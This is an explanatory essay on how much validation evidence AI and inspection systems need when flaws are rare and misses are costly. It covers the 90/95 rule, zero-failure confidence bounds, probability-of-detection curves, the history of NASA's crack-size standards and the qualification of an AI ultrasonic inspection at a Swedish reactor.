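# How much validation evidence AI should need when data are scarce and misses are costly

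## What a small test can and cannot show

Engineers, doctors and carmakers use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for things that are rare and dangerous to miss, such as a crack in a reactor part, disease in a scan or an unusual obstacle on a road. Before anyone relies on such a system, its makers have to offer validation evidence, meaning evidence that it works well enough for its intended use. A regulator or customer sets an evidence threshold, which is the amount and kind of evidence it requires. A well-run factory makes very few cracked parts, so the makers of a crack detector have little real material to test it on, but a single missed crack may break an engine apart.

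Suppose a detector that reads ultrasonic signals from metal parts is tested on 29 cracks, all of about the same size, and finds every one. Its makers can then say, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 90% of cracks of that size. Engineers write this result as 90/95, and NASA requires it for crack inspections on spacecraft parts. The test score of 100% is a poor forecast of later performance, because a detector that misses one crack in twenty would still find all 29 more than a fifth of the time.

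A miss, or false negative, is a crack that the detector does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a crack that is not there. Inspectors call this a false call, the term used in ASTM's *E2862-23* (2023), an industry standard for analysing hit-or-miss trials. The detection rate is the share of real cracks that the detector finds. Doctors call it sensitivity. Inspectors call it the probability of detection, or POD, and relate it to crack size because large cracks are usually easier to find than small ones. Specificity is the share of sound parts that the detector passes.

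A detection rate means little unless the specificity is also reported. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, a NASA manual by Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), gives the extreme case of an inspector who calls every spot a flaw and so detects 100% of the flaws. A test therefore needs uncracked metal as well as cracked metal. For hit-or-miss results, AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of an engineering handbook on structures that tolerate damage, recommends at least twice as many uncracked places as cracked ones.

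### The bound after a clean run

How bad could the detector be and still have found all 29? Suppose it misses a share p of cracks of this size. It finds any one crack with probability 1 − p, and n different cracks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The confidence bound is the worst miss rate still compatible with the result, and at 95% confidence that means the p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance of happening:

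(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The upper bound on the miss rate is 10.1% for 28 cracks, just too high to support a claim of 90% detection, and 9.8% for 29. The number 29 is used only because it is the smallest number of cracks that brings the bound below 10%.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it needs no calculator. It is accurate even for small samples. At 20 patients, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula 14%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and applies it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series,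 the results were still compatible with a rate of 4 such events per 1,000 operations, or of 12 per 100.

| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, with no misses | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 30 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 3,000 |

A test needs ten times as many cracks to support a claimed miss rate ten times lower. Someone has to grow each crack in a specimen, measure it and pay for it.

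The 95% describes the procedure, though people often read it as a statement about the detector. If the makers repeated the whole demonstration many times with fresh cracks, at least 95% of the bounds they calculated would be on the safe side of the truth. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular detector finds nine cracks in ten. To calculate that chance, one has to state what one believed about the detector before the test, for instance from the record of similar detectors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating such beliefs openly because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

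If the detector misses even one of the 29 cracks, the test no longer supports the 90/95 claim. A tester who expects misses can plan a larger test. AFGROW's *POD Analysis* lists 90/95 as requiring 46 cracks if the detector may miss one, 61 if it may miss two and 75 if it may miss three. A larger test is often the better choice because good detectors often fail the small one. A detector that finds 97.6% of cracks has only an even chance of finding 29 out of 29, and one that finds 99.5% still fails about one time in seven. If both detectors find all 29, the results don't show which is better, and the makers of either can claim only 90/95.

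If a tester planned for 29 cracks, saw one miss and wants to continue, the handbook's remedy is to test at least 17 more, which brings the total to 46. This is slightly too lenient. A detector that finds exactly 90% of cracks has a 4.7% chance of passing at the first attempt, and a further 2.5% chance of missing one crack and then finding the next 17. Its overall chance of passing is therefore about 7%, when the tester meant to allow 5%. Testers raise this chance whenever they look at the results before deciding whether to stop.

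*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks the results during testing. It applies to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision and can fail in many different ways. A developer can repair the kinds of failure it has already seen, so the paper bounds the probability that the next run produces a new kind. The method recalculates the bound after every run, and the guarantee covers all of these bounds at once, so the developer can stop testing once the bound is low enough.

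Bounding several kinds of miss separately takes even more tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) treats a wrong amount, a wrong identifier and a wrong currency as separate critical errors, each with its own bound. To have ten such bounds hold together with 95% confidence, a tester can split the 5% allowance into ten portions of 0.5%. Ruling out a 10% miss rate then takes 51 clean tests for each kind of error instead of 29, for a total of 510.

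### What the arithmetic assumes

All of these numbers depend on three assumptions: that the tests are independent, that the test cracks are representative (enough like the cracks met in use for the error rate to carry over), and that the system in use is the one that was tested. The formula has no term for any of these assumptions, so a tester can violate all three and still get a bound that looks credible.

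Independence is the easiest assumption to break by accident, because specimens are expensive and inspections are cheap. Inspecting 29 cracks twice does not give 58 independent tests. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations* (NDI is nondestructive inspection) explains that repeated inspections of one crack give information about that crack but not about how cracks differ. A crack with an awkward shape or angle may be hard to find every time. The handbook also rules out rerunning the same 29 specimens after a failed trial in the hope of reaching a total of 57 out of 58.

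The upper limit on an error rate can change severalfold depending on what is counted as one case. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested a method for evaluating AI systems and found no false admissions across 20 physical components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. Counting the same data as 54 pairings of a component with an operating regime lowers the limit to 5.4%. The trial rightly based its verdict on the 20 components, because readings from one component under different conditions are likely to resemble each other.

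AI developers need thousands of examples to train a detector, and where real flaws are scarce, they make more examples from the few they have. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes how. An engineer scans a specimen with a real flaw, compares the recording point by point with one from a flawless stretch of the same metal, and keeps the difference as the flaw's signal. Software then adds that signal to other places in the scan, or to scans of other specimens, creating a "virtual flaw" each time. This gives developers an almost unlimited supply of flaws, which is a real help for training.

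Testing on the copies shows only whether the detector can find the same flaw against many backgrounds. Suppose a tester makes 100 copies of each of three real flaws and the detector finds all 300. Entering 300 in the formula gives an upper bound below 1% on the miss rate. But if the worry is that the next real crack will look unlike those three, n is 3 and the bound is 63%.

A sample can also fail to represent what the system will meet. Notches cut by an electric spark are cheap and easy to measure, but the AFGROW handbook calls them poor substitutes for real fatigue cracks in eddy-current inspection of surfaces, though it allows that they may be the only choice for ultrasonic inspection below the surface. The sizes of the test flaws matter too. *Review of statistical methods used in quantifying NDT reliability* (2003), on nondestructive testing, describes a pipeline operator who wanted 90/95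 for weld flaws 2 mm deep. The system found all 31 flaws deliberately made in the test welds, but their depths varied, and the analysts had to include flaws up to 4 mm deep to get the 29 they needed. Counting hits therefore proved 90/95 for 4 mm flaws but not for smaller ones. The analysts reached 2 mm by using the strength of each signal, which showed how far the small flaws were above the alarm threshold, information that a count of hits leaves out.

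The last assumption is that nothing changes after the trial. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* states that, for conventional inspection, the 90/95 result no longer applies if the test settings, the material or the laboratory process differ from those in the trial. With an AI system, the model can change too. Developers who want a test result to last usually offer a frozen model, which has stopped learning, so that users get the version that was tested. Retraining the model on new data may well improve it, but the 29 hits are evidence only about the old version.

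### From a miss rate to a risk

A detector that may miss one crack in ten sounds unfit for any part whose failure could bring down an aircraft. It would be, if every part had a crack. Suppose that 1 part in 1,000 has one and that the detector misses 10% of them. Then

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

so 1 part in 10,000 enters service with a crack that nobody knows about. If a second, independent inspection a year later also misses 10%, the figure drops to 1 in 100,000. (Sending the same detector back over the same crack would achieve much less, for the reason that repeated looks do not count as new tests.) And a cracked part is still some way from a broken one, because designers leave margins and cracks take time to grow.

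If a bad batch of metal instead puts cracks in 1 part in 10, then 1 part in 100 will be cracked and missed by the same detector. The risk is a hundred times larger, even though the miss rate and the consequence of a failure are unchanged. So the severity of a miss cannot by itself determine how much evidence to require. A regulator also has to know how common the flaw is and what else could prevent a miss from causing an accident.

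Aviation engineers do this calculation explicitly. Iowa State University compares the 90% detection rate with the target for commercial aircraft, a catastrophic failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour, and estimates that a single inspection may contribute only one of the nine factors of ten, so the rest must come from other safeguards. Engineers who design for damage tolerance assume that a crack of the reliably detectable size is present even when the inspection found none, and check that the structure can bear it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on engine rotors, *AC 33.14-1*, includes fracture-resistant design and control of the manufacturing process alongside inspection, and judges calculated failure rates against a "design target risk". A later FAA circular, *Damage Tolerance of Axial Blade Slot Features in High-Energy Turbine Engine Rotors*, keeps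 the older rule that a rotor must be retired before it has been through enough cycles of use to start a crack, and adds the damage-tolerance calculation.

The 10% is a worst-case limit, and the 1 in 1,000 may be one too, if it comes from examining 3,000 parts and finding no cracks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level of each one implies. The product is safe to quote as an upper limit, but it is a poor basis for comparing two options, because the one with less data, or with more protections and so more limits to multiply, can look worse than it is.

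When there is little other evidence that a system is safe, testing has to show directly that its failure rate is very low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how quickly this becomes impractical for general AI models, which developers test with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise about fourteenfold, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Even 100,000 independent prompts with no harmful answer cannot double the odds that the harm rate is half a given value once that value is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The same arithmetic, applied to miles driven, limits what test drives can prove about driverless cars. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

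### Evidence of other kinds

A mechanistic check examines how a system reaches its output, to see whether it relies on the right features. Suppose that all 29 cracked specimens came from one workshop, which polished them a little differently from the sound ones. A detector that had learned to recognise the polish would score 29 out of 29 and then fail on real parts. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the available data but has no lasting connection with it. Counting hits will not expose a shortcut if the test specimens share it, but tracing which part of the signal drives the output may. The check usually cannot provide a miss rate, since a detector that attends to the right part of the signal can still miss faint cracks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies a simple type of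 neural network, proposes calculating the probability of a rare event from the network's internal weights, without needing the event to occur in a test. So far the method has good guarantees only for networks at the very start of training, when their weights are still random, so it cannot yet be relied on to validate a trained detector.

Field monitoring means collecting evidence about performance after a system enters use. It can help check assumptions made in a test, because it covers real parts and can reveal changes in the equipment, the material or the model. Koshti and colleagues include it in their NASA manual, with guidance on keeping an inspection as capable in the field as it was in the trial. A false alarm is found quickly because somebody examines the part and finds it sound, but a miss looks like a correct pass until a later inspection finds the crack or the part breaks. Measuring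 the miss rate sooner requires re-examining parts that the detector passed, using a method that can find cracks the detector missed. If 1 in 10,000 of those parts has a hidden crack, finding each miss takes about 10,000 re-examinations.

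## NASA's standard for finding cracks in spacecraft parts

NASA's 90/95 rule comes from fracture control, the work of making sure that a crack does not destroy a spacecraft. NASA calls a part fracture-critical if its failure could be catastrophic. Engineers assess the damage tolerance of such a part by assuming a crack in the worst place and at the worst angle, then calculating or testing whether it would grow until the part broke. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the history of the Space Shuttle's 1974 fracture control plan, which relied on ordinary inspection only if the part would last more than four service lifetimes with the crack in it.

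Designers have to assume that a part contains a crack as large as any that inspectors might have missed. Suppose the smallest crack an inspector has ever found was 0.5 mm deep, but the inspector sometimes misses cracks 2 mm deep. Designers who took 0.5 mm as the starting size could approve a part that a 2 mm crack would break. They need the largest crack that inspectors could miss to be smaller than the largest crack that the part can survive.

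Inspectors can miss a crack of any size, so NASA uses the 90/95 size as a cutoff and assumes they will find any larger crack. This approximation works because detection usually improves with size, and because designers leave a gap between the size inspectors can find and the size that would break the part.

NASA has two ways to set the crack size that inspectors can be relied on to find. For common methods, it publishes a table of "Standard" crack sizes that most trained and certified inspectors should be able to find, and doesn't test each inspector. Designers who need to rely on finding smaller cracks, or whose parts differ too much from the flat panels behind the table, have to use "Special" inspection, for which every inspector must demonstrate 90/95. The current rules are in NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023).

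### The 29-crack test and the POD curve

In the simplest demonstration, an inspector passes by finding 29 out of 29 cracks. An inspector who misses one can still pass by finding 45 out of 46. NASA uses cracks of one target size and mixes them with uncracked specimens. The result applies to that inspector, procedure and crack size, and does not show how much smaller a crack the inspector could have found.

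The test should also be blind. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, recommend giving each inspector the specimens in a different random order, with labels that reveal nothing about the cracks. They also recommend a pace similar to that of real work, since an inspector with unlimited time may find cracks in a specimen that they would miss on a flight part.

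To learn how detection changes with size, testers use cracks of many sizes and fit a probability-of-detection (POD) curve. Each crack gives one result, a hit or a miss. The most common curve is the logistic:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ ln a))

Here a is the crack size and ln a is its natural logarithm. Software chooses the b₀ and b₁ that make the observed hits and misses most probable. The curve is S-shaped, close to zero for tiny cracks, steep in the middle and close to one for large cracks. A larger b₁ makes the middle steeper, and changing b₀ moves the whole curve towards smaller or larger cracks.

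The size at which the curve reaches 90% is called a90. A 90% chance of detection means odds of 9 to 1, so

a90 = e^((ln 9 − b₀) / b₁).

Suppose the fitted curve gives a 50% chance of finding a 1 mm crack and a 90% chance of finding a 2 mm crack. On this curve, each doubling of a crack's size multiplies the odds of finding it by nine, so the chance is almost 99% for a 4 mm crack and 10% for a 0.5 mm crack.

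But a90 is an estimate, and another set of cracks would have given a slightly different curve. Testers therefore calculate its upper 95% confidence limit, called a90/95. If a90 is 2 mm, a90/95 might be 2.5 mm, and designers would have to assume a 2.5 mm crack. Testing more cracks usually brings the two closer together, which can save weight in the finished part.

The usual guide to these studies is MIL-HDBK-1823A, a 2009 US Department of Defense handbook. It recommends using at least 40 cracks if the instrument records a graded signal and at least 60 if it records only a hit or miss, because hit-or-miss results leave out the strength of the signal.

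The spread of crack sizes can matter more than the number of cracks. If an inspector finds 60 cracks that are all 10 mm deep, or misses 60 tiny ones, the results show almost nothing about the size at which detection begins to fail. For hit-or-miss methods, Parker and colleagues relay advice to choose sizes ranging from those that inspectors find about 3% of the time to those that they find about 97% of the time. The inspector should miss between 30% and 50% of the cracks, and about half of the cracks should lie between the smallest hit and the largest miss. According to one study that the paper cites, adding more cracks helps little beyond about 90 well-chosen ones.

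Choosing sizes this way requires some idea of the curve before the study starts. This is one reason Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), in *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*, want a statistician on the team during planning. A bad choice of sizes is expensive to fix once the cracks have been grown and measured, often by breaking the specimens open.

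NASA is less strict about false alarms and sets no maximum rate. The guidance recommends that each inspector examine 60 uncracked places without a false alarm, which would show with only 50% confidence that the rate is no more than 1%. At the 95% confidence that NASA requires for detection, the same result would rule out only rates above 4.9%.

### The study behind the table

Much of the table of Standard sizes goes back to one 1973 study by C. R. Bishop of Rockwell International, a main contractor for the Shuttle. Engineers had inspected Apollo-era pressure vessels by proof testing, loading each one beyond its working pressure to see whether it survived. But the reusable Shuttle had to be safe from cracks too small for a proof test to reveal, and nobody knew how reliably inspectors could find them.

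Two contractors grew 420 fatigue cracks in 164 flat aluminium panels. Inspectors from three facilities examined the panels by four methods: radiography, which uses X-rays; ultrasonic inspection, which uses sound; eddy-current inspection, which detects disturbances in small electric currents sent through the surface; and penetrant inspection, which uses a fluorescent liquid that seeps into cracks. Seven inspectors used radiography and penetrant, and five used each of the other two. Bishop estimated a 90/95 size for each inspector, then used the average and spread of these sizes to estimate the size that 95% of all inspectors would find with 90/95 reliability. This was a new idea and a good one, because a table has to be safe for inspectors who never took the test.

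The study had no uncracked panels, so nobody can now calculate how often the inspectors raised false alarms.

The contractors had also etched every panel with chemicals before the inspections. They removed 0.05 mm of metal from the surface around about three-quarters of the cracks, and many cracks were then visible to the naked eye on close inspection. NASA requires etching before penetrant inspection because machining can smear metal over a crack, but the required etching is much lighter. It does not require etching before radiography or eddy-current inspection. The contractors' tests had shown that heavy etching made cracks much easier to find by radiography, possibly because it widened them near the surface.

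The calculation behind 29 out of 29 also assumes that every crack is equally hard to find. Bishop's panels had only a few cracks of any one size, so Bishop started with the largest cracks and kept adding smaller ones as long as the group still met the 90/95 requirement. The smallest crack in the group became the inspector's 90/95 size. For one eddy-current inspector, the group ran from 0.4 mm to 4.5 mm deep. Easy hits on deep cracks could therefore make up for misses on shallow ones, even though the 90/95 size was supposed to show how reliably the inspector found shallow ones.

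Even this did not produce an answer for some inspectors, so Bishop extrapolated in 9 of the 24 analyses, including 6 of the 7 for radiography. When Parker and colleagues repeated the grouping method on the radiography results, they found that the sizes for three inspectors had a confidence level of 50% or less instead of 95%, and two of those were below 20%.

They then fitted modern POD curves to the original hits and misses. These are the sizes that 95% of inspectors should be able to find with 90/95 reliability, with the inches converted to millimetres:

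| Method | Measure of crack size | Bishop, 1973 | Reanalysis, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography | Depth as a share of metal thickness | 70% | 83% |
| Ultrasonic | Area of the crack face | 4.6 mm² | 11.9 mm² |
| Eddy current | Depth | 1.0 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Penetrant | Area of the crack face | 6.2 mm² | 5.6 mm² |

For radiography, the change means that a designer should assume a crack through 83% of the metal's thickness, instead of 70%. Even 83% may be too optimistic for unetched panels, because the new statistics still rely on the old specimens, which were etched. The 2019 edition of NASA's standard, the last before the current one, still used 70%.

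The published figure for penetrant inspection is slightly more cautious than the reanalysed one, but only by accident. Bishop made an error taking a square root and published 6.2 mm² instead of the 2.6 mm² the method gave. That error more than offset the optimism in the grouping method.

The reanalysis also depends on judgement. Parker and colleagues left out one penetrant inspector, whose 90/95 size was 17 times the average of the others, and one eddy-current inspector, because each had a very strong influence on the result. Such inspectors may have used faulty equipment or lost some paperwork. An earlier reviewer of the eddy-current data had already noticed misses that seemed unrelated to crack size and suspected skipped or unrecorded inspections. But the table is supposed to protect astronauts from weak inspectors too. Including the omitted eddy-current inspector in the same formula gives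 a depth of about 1.9 mm instead of 1.4 mm.

NASA's new method calls for at least ten inspectors who represent the people who will do the work. It also lowers the share of inspectors that the crack size has to cover, from 95% to 90%. NASA had no requirement for this share, so the team based it on past practice and discussions with inspection and fracture specialists.

Other entries in the 2019 table have even less evidence to support them. Parker and colleagues found no detection studies that supported the sizes for cracks at edges and holes, and they could not confirm the values for magnetic-particle inspection, which is used on steel. People who had worked on the standard told them that many of the sizes came from engineering judgement and computer simulation.

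The origin of the 90/95 threshold is also obscure. Bishop calculated sizes for both 90% and 95% detection without recommending either, and suggested only that the value should lie near the bend at the top of the S-curve. Bishop favoured 95% confidence because it was already common in quality control. NASA later settled on 90/95, and Parker and colleagues found no document that explained why. The threshold may still be sensible for spacecraft parts, where designers have worked with it for decades. But anyone who uses it for an AI system in another field cannot assume that it was derived from an acceptable level of risk.

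### How much a record without failures proves

NASA has used the Standard sizes in most of its human spaceflight designs for nearly 50 years, and Parker and colleagues report no known failure attributed to them. This record is evidence that the whole system of design, manufacturing and inspection is safe, but it is much weaker evidence that the sizes are right.

Leser, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology to Evaluate the Feasibility of Descoping Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, give a formula that explains the difference. It multiplies the crack rate by the miss rate, as in the earlier example of 1 cracked part in 1,000, and then by the chance that a missed crack grows until the part fails:

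P(failure) = P(crack exists) × P(inspector misses it) × P(missed crack causes failure)

If the first and third factors are small, the second can be quite bad without anyone noticing. The study's data on the first factor come from SpaceX, which had asked whether it could drop some inspections that rarely found anything and gave NASA access to its records. In 33,630 eddy-current inspections of machine-drilled bolt holes, inspectors found six crack-like features, or about one in 5,600 holes.

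Suppose cracks are that common, and compare inspectors who miss 10% of them with inspectors who miss 30%. Among 10,000 holes, the first group would on average miss 0.18 cracks and the second 0.54. Even if every missed crack caused a failure, the chance of seeing no failures would be 84% with the better inspectors and 59% with the worse ones. If only one missed crack in ten caused a failure, the chances would be 98% and 95%. A clean record is likely in both cases, so it hardly helps to tell the two groups apart. The argument is weaker for welds and castings, which the study excluded because their quality varies more. If cracks were more common there, a bad inspection method would be more likely to lead to failures that reveal it.

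SpaceX argued that an inspection that finds almost nothing adds almost no reliability. Leser and colleagues disagreed, because if inspectors find 90% of dangerous cracks, removing the inspection makes a failure from such a crack at least ten times as likely. The risk may still be small, but someone has to show that it is. NASA's risk scale gives a part that meets all the fracture rules less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure, but the study acknowledges that NASA assumes this figure and has not demonstrated it. To justify the same figure without inspections, SpaceX would need at least 3 million past inspections that found no flaw, as the rule of three predicts.

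Old inspection records also need extensive cleaning before they can be used. The first search of SpaceX's database returned 54,807 inspections with a rejection rate above 2%, about a hundred times the final figure. The team then removed duplicate forms, unfinished forms and holes of the wrong kind, discarded two years in which the reporting rules kept changing, and stopped counting holes that passed after a light honing cleaned up the surface. Each step had a good reason, but anyone using years of field data as validation evidence for an AI system should expect to do the same work and to find that the error rate depends on it.

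### Getting by with ten cracks

For many parts, NASA cannot make even 29 suitable cracks. Koshti and colleagues describe a method for such cases, for which they recommend at least ten cracks of the target size and 40 measurements of uncracked metal. The method gets more information from each crack by using the strength of the signal, so it works only with instruments that record a graded signal.

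The tester first finds the average signal from the cracks and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the signals vary, and does the same for the uncracked metal. Two formulas then give two signal levels:

highest alarm level that still detects enough cracks = average crack signal − k₁ × standard deviation

lowest alarm level that avoids too many false alarms = average uncracked signal + k₂ × standard deviation

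The first corresponds to 90/95 detection and the second to a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, also with 95% confidence. The multipliers k₁ and k₂ come from statistical tables and are larger for small samples, so a tester with few cracks must meet a stricter limit. k₁ is about 2.36 with ten cracks and about 1.78 with 30.

Suppose ten cracks give an average signal of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and 40 uncracked places give an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 8. The first formula gives 76. For 40 measurements k₂ is about 2.94, so the second gives 44. Any alarm level from 44 to 76 satisfies both requirements. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the tester can set the alarm at 44 to catch weaker signals. If the first formula gives a lower number than the second, no alarm level satisfies both requirements, and the designers may have to accept a larger assumed crack.

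Using a smaller sample requires the tester to assume that the signals, or their logarithms, follow a normal distribution. Ten cracks are too few to check this, so the tester has to justify it with physics and larger sets of earlier data. The signal must also grow with crack size and stay below the top of the instrument's scale. The uncracked measurements have to include every important source of variation, such as rough surfaces, temperature and the way an inspector holds the probe. As in any POD test, the cracks must be representative of real ones or harder to find.

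The bell-curve assumption matters most for the faintest signals, where it is hardest to check. If slightly more than one crack in ten is pressed so tightly shut that it gives almost no signal, the true detection rate is below 90%. But a sample of ten cracks will contain none of the tight ones about a third of the time, and the formula may then give a comfortable margin. A sample of 29 will miss them less than 5% of the time. The 29-crack test needs 19 more cracks because it doesn't assume the signals follow any particular distribution.

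Koshti and colleagues published the method in 2021, when NASA allowed it only with case-by-case approval. They warn that inspectors in the field have not always matched their test performance, and recommend tracking the background signal from flight parts for signs that the equipment, the surfaces or the inspector's work has changed. A tester who wanted to use the method on a neural network's output would have to check the assumptions again, because many networks are trained to give scores close to 0 or 1, which don't form a bell curve.

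### What the Air Force asks of machine learning

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has applied the same handbook to software that reads inspection data. In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* (2023), Lindgren, a scientist at the laboratory, argues that a machine-learning system needs the same kind of POD study as any other inspection method if engineers will base safety decisions on it. The minimums of 40 and 60 cracks still apply to testing, and developers need separate cracks for training.

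Few examples of real cracks are available. When an aircraft fleet starts to develop cracks in one place, engineers strengthen or replace the part, which ends the supply of examples. Simulated cracks can help with training, but only if they vary as real ones do. Eddy-current signals from cracks of the same size can differ by more than 20% of the instrument's screen height, and up to 22 factors can affect the inspection of a simple joint between two fastened metal sheets. Lindgren (2023) adds in *Aviation-Based Nondestructive Evaluation Data Analytics* that fully validating a simulation would take a real data set of similar size, which removes much of the saving.

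Lindgren illustrates the danger of small training sets with an experiment on artificial data. Researchers trained a neural network on sets of between 50 and 14,000 points, with different amounts of noise added. Average error fell as the sets grew and the noise shrank, but with small sets some results were far worse than the average even without noise. Lindgren compares these outliers to large missed cracks. The comparison is loose, because the experiment included no cracks and did not measure a miss rate. But it shows why a good average is not enough for a designer who needs to know the largest crack an inspection could miss.

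The laboratory's own successful systems use less machine learning than one might expect. Their software combines rules copied from experienced inspectors, physical models and, in some cases, learned patterns. The best-documented example went into service in 2004 and uses ultrasonic signals to look for cracks in a wing beam of the C-130 transport aircraft, where other features of the structure can produce similar signals. Developers refined it on more than 2,000 inspection opportunities, some in parts taken from real aircraft and others in mock-ups, and then tested the entire process in a full POD study before anyone relied on it.

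In service, field teams collected the data, the software marked suspicious signals, and an engineer made the final decision on each one. Lindgren regards keeping people involved as one of the main reasons for the success. People can reject bad data and handle odd cases that the software was not built for. But an engineer who sees only the marked signals can correct false alarms but can't catch cracks that the software missed, so the POD study has to establish the software's miss rate on its own.

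## The AI qualified to inspect reactor heads at Ringhals

In June 2025, inspectors at the Ringhals nuclear power plant in Sweden began using an AI model to look for cracks in a reactor head, the thick steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Like the Air Force's software, the model marks suspicious signals, and people make the final decisions. The Finnish company Trueflaw developed the model with the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). According to Trueflaw's press release, *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025), this was the first use of machine learning in a qualified nuclear inspection. To qualify an inspection, experts independent of the inspection team formally check that it can find the flaws it is meant to find.

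Between 60 and 80 metal tubes pass through the head of a pressurised water reactor, and operators control the reaction through them. Engineers call each opening a penetration. Heat and pressure can crack the metal, so inspectors move an ultrasonic probe over the inside of every penetration while the reactor is shut down. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) puts the length of the data from one head at about four miles (more than 6 km), of which signs of a crack may take up 6 mm. A US government laboratory has estimated that an analyst needs about 90 minutes for each penetration, which comes to 90 to 120 hours for a whole head. Analysts get tired working in shifts around the clock to finish before the reactor restarts.

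The usual technique detects the faint sound waves that spread out from the tip of a crack, which appear as an arc in the recorded image. A crack on the inner surface of the tube can also interrupt the line left by the wave that travels directly between the probes. EPRI trained the model to recognise both patterns, according to its 2022 technical brief.

### Tests on flawed mock-ups

In the 1980s, inspectors had serious trouble finding cracks in the pipes of US boiling water reactors. Regulators nearly made plants shut down until their owners repaired or replaced the pipes, according to EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026). In 1989 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published new inspection rules, called Appendix VIII. A report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the change revolutionary, because earlier rules had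 prescribed how to inspect, while the new ones required inspectors to show that the inspection worked. They had to find and measure flaws in samples made to resemble defective reactor parts.

EPRI runs these tests for US plants and now owns more than 700 mock-ups. It added new ones in the 2000s, after plants found a different kind of cracking in nickel alloys, including in a head penetration.

Mock-ups are too expensive for a plant to have one for every crack that might occur. Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, quote a calculation by the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), a group led by nuclear utilities. To show with 95% confidence that an inspection finds at least 95% of flaws of one type, inspectors would have to find 59 out of 59, and repeat this for every other type.

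The European method avoids this by combining trials with a technical justification, a written case that the inspection will work across its whole range. The current version of the method is ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026). The justification can draw on physics, computer models, laboratory studies and experience from other plants. ENIQ's *Strategy and Recommended Contents for Technical Justifications* (2010) gives an example of a claim it has to support: that a procedure will reliably find all fatigue cracks of a certain orientation that are more than 5 mm high and 15 mm long, tilted by up to 5°, in stainless steel pipes with walls 20 to 60 mm thick.

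To defend that claim, an engineer works out how each of these quantities affects the signal. The echo might be weakest from the smallest crack, at the full 5° tilt, in the thickest wall. The engineer then has a few such cracks made for the trial. If the inspectors find them, there is a physical reason to expect that they would also find larger cracks at easier angles, so a few worst-case flaws can represent thousands of possible ones.

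The argument fails if the engineer picks the wrong worst case. Gandossi and Simola point out that, in inspections that rely on waves from crack tips, a large buried crack can be harder to detect than a small one if its tip lies closer to the surface. ENIQ also acknowledges that using fewer test pieces means relying more on expert judgement. The method works only for flaws that somebody has described in advance, and ENIQ considers qualification impossible when nobody can specify the type and position of the defects.

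Swedish regulations, quoted in Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E*, require operators to use qualified systems to inspect reactor vessels. The Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) qualifies these systems. Under SQC's *Qualification Process* (2022), the technical justification must show that the flaws in the test pieces are representative and that the system would also handle possible types of flaw missing from the test pieces.

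### What changes for machine learning

ENIQ's guidance for AI is *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), known as Recommended Practice 13. It distinguishes systems by what people still do. If an analyst reads all the data and the AI only adds alerts, the analyst can still find a crack that the AI missed. If the analyst reads only what the AI flags, the qualification must focus on whether the AI misses anything.

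A conventional justification can use physics to explain why a tilted crack returns a weaker echo, but nobody can yet derive from physics how a neural network with very many learned settings will respond to that echo. ENIQ therefore expects the case for an AI system to rest more on experiments. Physics can still help show that simulated flaws are realistic enough to train on.

ENIQ also requires a frozen model. EPRI's first field trial, at a US plant in early 2022, shows why a team might want to retrain one. The model flagged about 5% of the data from the plant's previous inspection, partly because it reacted to a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes. EPRI's team retrained it on site with three files from that inspection, checked it against benchmark data and cut the flag rate to 2%. The retrained model was better, but under ENIQ's rules it would have needed its own qualification. ENIQ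 mentions the option of training a second copy on new data while the qualified copy does the work, as long as the second copy is qualified before it is used.

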